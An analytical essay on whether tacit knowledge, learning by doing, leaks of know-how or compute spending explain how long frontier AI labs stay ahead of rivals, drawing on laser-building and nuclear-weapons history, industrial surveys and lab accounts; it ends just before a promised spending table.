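# Tacit knowledge and learning by doing as sources of durable leads in frontier AI

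## What counts as know-how, learning by doing and a lead

Frontier labs are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the world's most capable AI models. Rivals tend to match a frontier lab's best model after a delay. The length of that delay affects which firms make money and how long everyone else has to prepare before a new capability spreads.

One explanation for the delay comes from manufacturing, particularly chip-making. A factory that has run for years usually makes better and cheaper goods than a newcomer with the same machines, because its staff have learned things that aren't in any manual. If training AI models works like that, a rival could match a frontier lab's budget and still trail it. Others argue that AI know-how leaks out within months, or that it matters little compared with computing power. Part of this disagreement comes from people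 using the same terms differently. "Know-how" can mean a three-line trick or judgement built up over a decade of practice, and two six-month leads can have quite different causes.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people or teams use but cannot fully write down, so it passes mainly through practice and contact. Its opposite, codified knowledge, is written down in papers, code or documents well enough for a skilled outsider to use. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the observation in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for example, can pick out a familiar face among thousands without knowing how they do it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the similar example of a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how. He argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues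 while attending to something else, and cannot report the cues because she never attends to them directly.

"Cannot tell" might mean that nobody could ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody has yet. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and a person picks it up only by living among those who have it. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to guess what the drivers will do.

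The three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how hard they are to make explicit. Relational knowledge is the easiest. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason", as when somebody is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Somatic knowledge can in principle be explained scientifically. Polanyi gave a formula for how sharply a cyclist must steer at a given speed and tilt. People don't ride by using this formula, but a fast enough robot might. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make collective knowledge explicit. All three kinds feel alike to the learner, since the only way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has it.

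### The laser that would not lase

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), the study that made Collins's name, shows why the sorting is needed. It traces how seven British laboratories set about building a TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The hard part is passing an even electrical discharge through the gas at that pressure, where a spark would normally form. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, managed it in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The device was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, most of it for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

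By the summer of 1971 much had been written about the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent somebody to work there. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one. Contact with a laboratory that had a working laser did not guarantee success. First attempts after a visit often went wrong, and one group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

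The written instructions fell short partly by design. A member of Origin told Collins that an article gives enough to prove the work was done but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who received visitors held back more subtly, answering every question but volunteering nothing. But much of what was missing had not occurred to the writers. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains the plainest case. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, and anyone working from the circuit diagram stood it on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser didn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as their hosts had done.

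The know-how that laboratories passed on could also call for more precision than was needed. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Meanwhile, another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had working lasers. Collins reckons that the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

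Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins thought the case probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, because the field was new and the work was done by hand. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of his later book, raises the philosophical objection that builders who copied a short wire without knowing that its length mattered did not obviously *know* anything about it. This complicates the study of leads, because it means that know-how can be built into the layout of a machine and pass to people who never notice they have received it.

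Collins later came to think that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, which could be put into words but hadn't been. For example, someone could have told them, "Keep that wire short." What looked from outside like a deep craft was to a fair extent a collection of such remarks, though it took someone with a working laser to know which ones to make.

Learning by doing is improvement in cost, quality or speed that comes from the activity itself and grows with cumulative experience. In manufacturing, the experience curve expresses it as a formula linking unit cost to total output so far. The term describes how know-how is gained, whereas "tacit" describes how it is passed on. Origin's second design is an example. The team added a row of wires to disturb the electric field, found that the discharge improved for reasons other than the ones they had in mind, and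 continued by trial and error. One scientist told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Nobody could have arrived at that design by reasoning alone, yet much of it could then be explained over the phone. Arguments that extend findings from chip factories to AI labs go wrong when they overlook that know-how can be hard to gain but easy to pass on.

### Secrets, skills and routines

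In AI, people commonly use "know-how" to mean three things. These categories don't line up with Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, and they more closely reflect what a rival would have to do to acquire each one.

A secret is something its holder could state in a sentence or a few lines of code but does not. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Secrets are the purest form of relational knowledge, and a single conversation can be enough to give one away.

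A skill is an ability that a person can use but cannot pass on as instructions. An example in AI is research taste, the ability to choose which experiments and ideas are worth the computing power. An experienced researcher can give a novice rules of thumb, but the novice still won't know which rule applies to an odd result. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds an economic model on this feature. In the model, an outsider can see that an expert is productive but can learn the underlying insight only by working alongside her, and nobody can verify for the purposes of a contract that she has passed it on. A rival who wants the skill therefore has to hire the expert or develop one. Research taste doesn't fit neatly into any of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it is probably relational, made up of things nobody has thought to ask about,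 and some is the shared judgement of a community.

A routine is a way of working that no single member of a team could carry out or describe in full, because parts of it lie with different people and parts in their tools. Running a large training pipeline is an example in AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on how such know-how leaks, contrasts tricks that fit in a few sentences with pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code. The code is codified, so a thief could copy it, but not the team's knowledge of which alarms the night shift ignores, which settings have an undocumented dependence on one particular set of machines, and whom to wake when a run goes wrong. A competitor with only the code might be in the position of the laboratories that had only the circuit diagram.

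### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these values automatically, and most of the know-how is about how to train well.

Long before the main training run, a team trains many cheap models, changing one thing at a time and looking for patterns that should hold at larger sizes. The most important of these are the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power, or compute, used to train it. Amodei told CFR that he and his colleagues measured such trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would hold at costs of $100 million and beyond. Research taste matters most at this stage because teams have more ideas than compute to test them. A lab's secret record of failures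 matters too, because a lab that knows an attractive idea stops working at scale can avoid the expense of testing it.

This stage can cost far more than the final training run. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its V3 model. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, that figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, and analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

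Engineers next collect data such as text, code and images, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide on the proportions. A good filter or mixture is a secret that can be written on one page. Recognizing what will harm the model by looking at samples is a skill, and the machinery that processes the data at scale is closer to a routine.

Pretraining is the first large-scale stage of learning, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of its data. It occupies thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The know-how it requires includes network design, which often combines published techniques with private refinements, and cluster engineering, the job of making all those chips work as one machine. Chips fail, connections stall and calculations can become unstable, so engineers must save the state of the run, find the fault and restart without losing days. This stage depends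 on routine more than any other, and newcomers can practise it least, because a small cluster does not produce the failures of a large one.

Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. In newer methods, the model works through problems in areas like mathematics and programming and learns from its own reasoning. The core ideas can be explained briefly, so they leak easily, but it takes skill to design good practice problems and to notice when a model has learned to score well without solving the task.

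### Lags, standing leads and protected leads

A leader's lead, or a follower's lag, is the time between the first model to reach a given capability and the follower's first model to match it. Release dates measure this gap imperfectly because firms can hold models back. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so comparing launch dates would have placed the company about six months behind its real position.

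If a lag has stayed at eight months for several years, it may be a standing lead or a protected lead, and you can't tell which from the lag alone. A standing lead persists because the leader keeps adding new advantages, though each one soon leaks. If the leader stopped adding them, the gap would close in about the time that leaks take. A protected lead would persist even if the follower matched the leader's spending, because the follower cannot quickly obtain the know-how.

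A short lead in time can be a large lead in effective compute, as some rough arithmetic shows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At those rates, a follower that does everything eight months after the leader has about a third of the leader's compute (five raised to the power of two-thirds is 2.9) and algorithms half as efficient. The leader therefore has nearly six times as much effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

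If the follower had the leader's budget and chips, the compute gap would disappear and only the twofold gap in algorithms would remain. With both trends continuing, effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year, so a factor of two is worth only about three months. More than half of the eight-month lag therefore came from spending.

Those three months may not be protected either. The budget also pays for research, and if the follower finds its own improvements as fast as the leader does, that gap will close too. The protected part of the lead is whatever remains because the follower's people lack the skill to find the improvements or the routines to use them. The figures are illustrative, and if anything three months is too high, because the estimate for algorithms includes published techniques that a follower gets at once.

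The natural measure of how well know-how protects a lead is the time an equally funded and determined follower would need to catch up. The British laser builders come close to a clean case of a lag caused by missing knowledge, because money was hardly an obstacle at £2,000 a laser. Their lag lasted until somebody made the right visit, and for the group with the exact copy it lasted indefinitely.

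## The case that training frontier models is a craft learned only by doing it

People who see training frontier models as a craft argue that a good training recipe depends on many choices that affect one another, and that nobody can afford to try all the combinations at full size. People who have trained large models before have a better idea of where to look. Their knowledge is partly in their heads, partly in their teams, and partly in tools that their employers don't share. On this view, a newcomer has to spend time as well as money.

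People who train these models have publicly made most of this case, and there is good evidence for some of it. The case depends mostly on its claim about where experience is held and whether anyone can get it another way.

### Choices that affect one another

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the large model of that name, describes several design choices that interact. The model is a mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and each fragment of text passes through only eight of them. Training has to spread the fragments evenly, and the engineers found that the best way to do this could change with the number of fragments each expert could accept before the system dropped the surplus. They also tried "shared" experts, which every fragment passes through. These helped when every layer of the network had experts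 but did little or nothing when only every other layer did, so a test in one layout would have misled an engineer working on the other.

Which design was better also depended on the company's own equipment. Compared with the design Microsoft chose, the layout with experts in every layer plus a shared expert was about 3% more efficient in arithmetic operations but about 18% less efficient in training time on Microsoft's machines and software. A rival with different software might be right to choose the opposite, so a published design may not suit a company that copies it.

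### Too few full-size tests

Microsoft chooses between designs by training a "ladder" of models of increasing size. The team fits a curve to the existing design, L = AC^(−α) + E, where L is the model's error, C is the cost of training and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove. To test a proposed change, the team uses the curve to find what the old design would have cost to reach the same error, then divides that by the cost with the change. A result of 1.3 means the old design would have cost 30% more. The team repeats this at several sizes because gains often shrink as models grow.

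The ladder extends to the size of the finished model, but a given comparison may stop at a much smaller size. The finished model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token, while the largest model in the comparison of layouts used 2.6 billion, about a thirteenth as many. Researchers can cover part of that gap by extrapolating the curve, but they have to rely on judgement for the rest.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its post-training at the time, described the same limit in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*). He said a lab could train plenty of models the size of GPT-2, but perhaps not run such comparisons at the size of GPT-4. A small model might also give the wrong answer, because it relies on memorisation where a larger one learns something more general. Josh Albrecht of the start-up Imbue said that year, on the Latent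 Space podcast episode *State of the Art*, that nobody wants to train 10 or 20 different 70-billion-parameter models to find the right one.

Post-training takes less compute to test than pretraining. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI describes how his team built Tülu 3, a post-training recipe, in 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models. Around 80% of the experiments used the smallest of three model sizes and normally finished in under a day, and Lambert finds that results now carry over to larger models very well. The compute needed for testing is therefore a good reason to expect craft in pretraining but a weaker reason to expect it in post-training.

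### How experience cuts the search

Suppose a new network layout and a new learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) each make a model 2% worse alone, but together make it 8% better. A team that tests one change at a time will reject both and never try the pair.

Suppose a training recipe has eight settings with four plausible values each. If any setting might interact with any other, the search covers all 4^8, or 65,536, combinations. An experienced researcher who knows that the settings interact only in four separate pairs can work through one pair at a time. Each pair has 16 combinations, one of which is in the starting recipe, so she needs 4 × 15 + 1 = 61 runs to find the best recipe. If she also knows that two of the four values for each setting never work, each pair has only four combinations left, and she needs 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 runs. A newcomer who tries 13 combinations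 at random has about a 12% chance of finding one of the best 1% of recipes, and needs about 230 runs to raise that chance to 90%.

The example shows why practitioners value a good first guess so highly, although real runs are noisier than this and no newcomer searches at random. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* quotes Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, on colleagues who could make "yolo runs" work. In a yolo run (short for "you only live once"), a researcher builds an ambitious new model in one go without testing each part. Wei had several times seen somebody succeed on the first or second try with choices that weren't obvious to the rest of the team. He couldn't say how they did it, and his best guess was "intuition built up from decades of running experiments".

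This is research taste in its strongest form. It is more than a list of values that work, since such a list goes out of date with each new design. Schulman told Patel that people who do well at reinforcement learning research know something about every part of the process, from algorithms to data collection, and let experiments change their minds while still reasoning from first principles about what ought to work. That description doesn't explain how to become such a researcher. Wei's account is also biased, because people remember the gambles that succeeded.

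### What Yi Tay could and couldn't take from Google

Yi Tay was one of the leads on Google's PaLM 2 model before he left in spring 2023 to train models at Reka, a start-up. *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*, his 2024 account, is useful because he still had his own experience but could no longer draw on Google's.

After leaving Google for Reka, Tay missed Google's infrastructure most. Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers, and some of them failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty chips. Others had storage so slow that saving the state of a run could time out. At Google, Tay had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. The Google software he knew best had little support outside the company and was hard to use for colleagues who had never worked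 there. His team built its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system.

Tay brought his intuition for training models with him to Reka. He explained that big labs scale up in stages, say from 1 billion parameters to 8, 64 and 300 billion, and keep what works best at each stage. Reka couldn't afford this, so the team ran a very small number of short tests, changed many settings at once and relied on gut feeling. Tay thought "a strong prior" was probably one of the easiest explanations for why so few trials were enough. Reka Core, released in April 2024, entered a popular public leaderboard in seventh place. According to Latent Space, the company had about 20 employees, fewer than five of them working on pretraining, and had raised some $60 million.

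Tay took his skill with him when he left Google but had to rebuild the routines, a painful process that took less than a year. Reka was also short of chips for about eight of the twelve months between his departure and the release of Core. The chip shortage explains the delay so well that lost know-how can't account for much of it. Tay's account also comes from a team that succeeded (he wrote that the gambles "fortunately turned out well"), and start-ups whose gambles failed have had less reason to write about them.

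More recent accounts show that training is still messy. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing AI models, says that research reports "only show what worked" and leave out the late-night debugging and unexplained jumps in error. Lewis Tunstall says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Microsoft AI attributes progress to the whole development process, including data pipelines, infrastructure and private tests, more than to any single model, and calls this process a "hill-climbing machine".

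Lambert argues that much of the know-how lies in how a lab is organised. He recommends keeping the core modelling team small even as the company grows, and making sure results from the latest runs reach decision-makers. He warns in Interconnects that large groups can do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it into one model. He thinks Google took the longest of the leading labs to get this right. If so, a shortage of talent or money is unlikely to have been the reason.

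### Schulman's moat

Patel asked Schulman whether better post-training would be a moat, meaning an advantage that rivals find hard to overcome. Schulman answered that there was "something of a moat" because post-training was complicated and required many skilled people, "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge", and accumulated research. He also said that the companies with the most serious pretraining efforts seemed to have the most serious post-training efforts.

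This is the best-known statement that post-training depends on tacit knowledge, but he then qualified it. He said a follower can train on the outputs of someone else's model, or use that model to judge its own answers, and that this "catches you up to a large extent". He thought the bigger companies probably weren't doing this, because it broke terms of service and would hurt their pride, but he expected smaller ones to do it to get started.

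Schulman was speaking before the public release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and post-training has since become a much larger undertaking. Microsoft argues that ability gained by copying other models comes faster but is harder to steer and less robust. The company says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without copying outside models and found it competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. This supports the view that a lab can learn the craft by practising it, but gives less support to the view that the craft keeps newcomers out.

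### The bomb designers

Nuclear weapons design is the best historical parallel, because designers there also had imperfect models, ran few full-scale tests and depended heavily on judgement. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons back would partly have to reinvent them.

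By the 1980s the nuclear weapons laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet designers considered a prediction within 25% of a bomb's actual yield pretty good. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because "it's too dynamic".

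The copying attempts are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on designers' accounts of their own work. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and made copying it a top national priority. The Soviets still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. They knew the principles and could list the components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The British took five years and had to change the design.

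The parallel is weaker than those figures suggest. Both countries had to produce the plutonium as well as design the bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this rules out any estimate of how long the design alone would have taken. Comparisons of AI labs have the same problem, because a lab needs compute as well as skill. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb did so faster. The bomb designers also had a motive to stress judgement, because many were arguing against a ban on testing. AI researchers have a motive too, since their pay depends partly on how rare their skills seem.

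The biggest difference between nuclear weapons design and AI is how quickly people can learn. A nuclear test was expensive, politically sensitive and destroyed the instruments nearest the blast. An AI team can run hundreds of small experiments in a few months, and anyone can query a rival's released model, whereas Soviet designers had no American bomb to take apart. AI methods also change too fast for a ten-year apprenticeship. Reasoning models date from 2024, so nobody has more than a few years' experience training one for public release.

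### Can anyone learn it from a book?

The weakest premise is that experience can be gained only by doing the work. In the worked example, the researcher saved thousands of runs by knowing which settings interact and which values fail, but she could have learned that by reading. Microsoft's engineers started with much that others had already worked out. They took the pattern of attention layers (which let the model relate one part of a text to another) from Google's Gemma 3, the compressed form of the experts from Nvidia, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments, from OpenAI. Software can replace some intuition too. Imbue released a tuning program that experiments on small models and learns how each setting should change with size, and Albrecht told Latent Space that this helped his team scale up without repeated attempts. A lab with enough compute can also run tests where Tay had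 to guess, so intuition may matter most to the labs furthest from the front.

Defenders can reply that written recipes describe the last model. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply methods like Tülu's, but that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Someone who reads Microsoft's account learns how the ladder works, but doesn't get the company's private tests, its software, its knowledge of which ideas failed or, most importantly, practice at finding the next recipe.

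I think this is a good reply, but it gives up a lot.

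## The case that know-how leaks and followers catch up in months

People who think know-how leaks can accept most of the case for craft, including that experienced teams find new techniques first, but they dispute how long a technique stays with the team that found it. A technique that took a year to find may take a minute to describe. The lab has to tell many of its employees about it before using it, and once the lab releases a model, rivals can see that something in it works. On this view, a follower doesn't need the leader's experience because it gets the results of that experience a few months later.

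### Small secrets with many holders

In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, for example by making them more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers ideas and working implementations, but not trained models, raw data or methods that are already public.

They list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks. Size is how much someone has to say or copy to pass it on. Access is how many employees need it to do their jobs. Medium is where it is stored, such as in code, on a slide or in somebody's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. Two more properties affect what the insight is worth to a rival. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware, and shelf life is how long it stays useful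 before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Even a perfectly kept secret stops providing a lead once a rival finds it independently.

An insight often exists in several places. A training recipe may be in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, so securing the code doesn't stop people from sharing the recipe.

The report's most important finding for leads is that an insight's strategic value doesn't seem to correlate with how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. If the most valuable insights also took the most information to convey, labs would get some protection without extra effort.

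Much of the report's evidence comes from a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts and from interviews with eight experts. They judged whether attackers at five levels of ability could use each of many methods to obtain insights. They worried most about people, including employees who reveal things in casual conversation or conference talks. They thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords or former employees.

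Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, and most worked in security. Their ratings are good evidence that outsiders can obtain insights, but little evidence of how often they do or how long a rival then takes to use one. The finding about value is also based on examples, because the report doesn't measure what particular insights are worth.

### Knowing that something works

Rivals can learn from a release even if nobody talks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's design from its benchmark results, outputs and speed. They may not be able to detect a subtle training trick, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see the idea behind it.

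Suppose a lab has twenty ideas for improving its model, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the lab tests them in random order, it will find the right one after 10.5 months on average. If a rival's release narrows the list to four, the average falls to 2.5 months. The release also makes the lab less likely to give up too early, because a poor result from an unproven idea could mean that either the idea or the attempt was bad, but a lab that has seen the idea work in a rival's product knows it should try again.

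### Secrecy as a choice

Labs may leak because they have done little to prevent it, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that people gossiped about the secrets at parties in San Francisco. Yet he thought that American labs' secrets, if guarded, could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four.

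Aschenbrenner thought labs could guard such secrets because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. The lab could vet and monitor those few. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though, he had heard from several people, an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's edge. That is hearsay, and the comparison is imperfect because AI labs sell access to their models, while trading firms don't sell access to their strategies.

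Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less hopeful about limiting how many people know a secret. They say a small team can hold some secrets, but many techniques have to reach engineers and support staff before a lab can use them. Both claims could be true. A few dozen people may be enough for one breakthrough, but a frontier model combines many, and the people who combine them have to know something about most of them.

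The RAND report's security levels show how tighter control would restrict staff. At the third of its five levels, teams work under codewords, and a researcher who wants to know about another team's training recipe gets a sanitised summary. At the fifth, teams work in separate shielded buildings, nobody works on the secrets from home, and staff may have to live on site. These barriers would make it harder to combine many groups' research into one model, which Lambert says large labs already struggle to do.

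Aschenbrenner answers that the country would be better off with labs working at 90% of their speed than with rivals taking everything. But an individual lab that works 10% more slowly loses 1.2 months a year to a rival that was equally fast, so the barriers benefit the lab only if they slow that rival by more than that. He accepts that this gives each lab a reason to do too little.

Labs have since become more careful about what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *New rules at Google DeepMind could slow down the pace of AI progress* (2025). The lab now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Google researchers had published the transformer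 in 2017, but one current researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the lab "putting out the transformer papers for general use now". DeepMind also has non-compete clauses that keep some British staff away from rivals for up to a year on full pay, according to former employees in Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*.

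Restrictions like these can backfire. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind began to do worse in the competition for staff at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and that researchers at Zeki, which tracks AI talent, think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. The timing doesn't prove that the rules were the cause, but if the researchers are right, a policy meant to keep know-how inside the lab has encouraged some of the people who have it to leave.

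It is harder to tell from outside how far labs restrict access among their own staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the basic measures in place, including sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. That is a guess, and they don't report what any particular lab does.

Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to pull far ahead once they stopped publishing, unless their secrets leaked. The labs do publish less, but the best open-weight models are still only months behind. Leaks would explain this, but so would followers finding the same techniques themselves. If the second explanation is right, better security would help the leaders less than he hoped.

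### How fast industrial know-how spreads

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American manufacturing firms and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how the new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop and introduce its own version. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes an earlier study in which he and two co-authors measured the time and money this takes. For 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms, they compared the cost of developing and introducing the original with a rival's cost of imitating it legally. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14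 the researchers relied on the innovating firm's estimates. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, though, imitation took either less than 40% of the original time or more than 100%.

Applied to AI, those ratios imply lags of months even if know-how leaks no more than usual. If a model takes a year to develop and a rival starts copying it on the day of release, the lag is about five months at a ratio of 40%, a little over eight at 70%, and twelve at 100%. If word of the project gets out halfway through development and the rival starts then, the eight-month lag shrinks to between two and three. The calculation is crude, because Mansfield's imitators often had to build pilot plants and factories, but it suggests that short development cycles explain much of why AI followers catch up quickly.

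*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study based on citations, found slower diffusion, with a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations overstate the delay, because a firm that learned something has to finish and publish its own work before a citation appears. Still, these lags fit the idea that firms hear about a rival's methods well before they can build on them.

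Two surveys asked managers which methods firms use to protect their innovations and how well they work. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the Yale survey, in which 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, in which managers at 1,478 research labs gave the share of their recent innovations that each method had protected effectively.

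| Method | Levin and colleagues: processes | Levin and colleagues: products | Cohen and colleagues: processes | Cohen and colleagues: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38% | 53% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 | not asked | not asked |
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23% | 35% |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 | 31% | 43% |
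| Manufacturing capabilities | not asked | not asked | 43% | 46% |

The rows on processes are the closest match for training recipes, since customers see the model but not how the lab made it. In the later survey, secrecy protected about half of new processes, more than any other method. It had also become much more important for products. Of the 33 industries Cohen and colleagues could compare, secrecy ranked among the top two ways to protect a new product in none in the Yale survey and in 24 in 1994. They don't know why, though one executive told them that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap".

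These figures count against the strongest version of the leak argument, in which secrecy hardly works. But both surveys record managers' opinions, and the Carnegie Mellon question counts innovations without weighing their value, so a firm could keep half its processes secret and still lose the most valuable ones. The high Yale scores for lead time and learning curves suggest that firms get much of their protection by moving first and improving quickly, which is compatible with a lasting lead.

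Levin and colleagues also asked how long a capable rival would need to duplicate an innovation. For a typical unpatented process, the median answer was a year or less in 74 of 129 lines of business. For a major unpatented process, it was one to three years in 84 of them, and a year or less in only 22. So catching up within months was normal for routine manufacturing improvements, but not for major ones.

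Of seven ways to learn about a rival's new process, the Yale managers rated doing their own research highest, at 4.8, and conversations with the innovator's employees lowest, at 3.6. In a group of 43 industries, however, personal contact mattered most, with hiring the innovator's researchers rated 5.1 and conversations 4.8. AI labs are probably more like that group, because they hire heavily from one another and cluster in a few cities.

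### Hearing an idea and making it work

The main objection to the leak argument is that people can hear an idea and still be unable to make it work. The British laser builders had a circuit diagram and still failed. About one in seven of Mansfield's products cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from specialised experience that no patent disclosed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen AI training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. This may also be why the Yale managers rated their own research so highly, since a firm that does no research in a field struggles to use what others find there.

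Those who think know-how leaks reply that a frontier lab's main rivals already employ experienced researchers and run their own ladders of test models, so a hint may be all they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had learned the core technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model they trained from then on, even without gaining a finished model.

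AI researchers can also check a rumour faster than the laser builders could, at least in post-training, where experiments are quick and a wrong guess wastes few resources. Reasoning models also spread quickly. DeepSeek released one competitive with the leading American models in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first.

This reply works well for post-training and for secrets that fit in a few sentences. It is weaker for pretraining, because a lab that learns the right idea for a new network design still has to test whether it works at scale on its own machines, which takes people who have done it before and a great deal of compute.

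## The case that computing power, not know-how, separates labs

A third view starts from the compute needed to test an idea at scale. People who hold it accept that the leading labs have skilled staff and useful secrets, but think the labs just behind them do too. They attribute the gap between the two groups to how many chips each can afford. The fullest statement of this view is *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI.

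A lead that comes from compute isn't protected, but it can last for years because few followers can raise enough money to match the leader, and Chinese labs can't freely buy the best chips.

### A tenfold gap in spending

Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The table's dollar figures come from Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which republishes Epoch's data, and its periods come from Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026). The last column scales part-year figures up to a full year, assuming spending stayed level.

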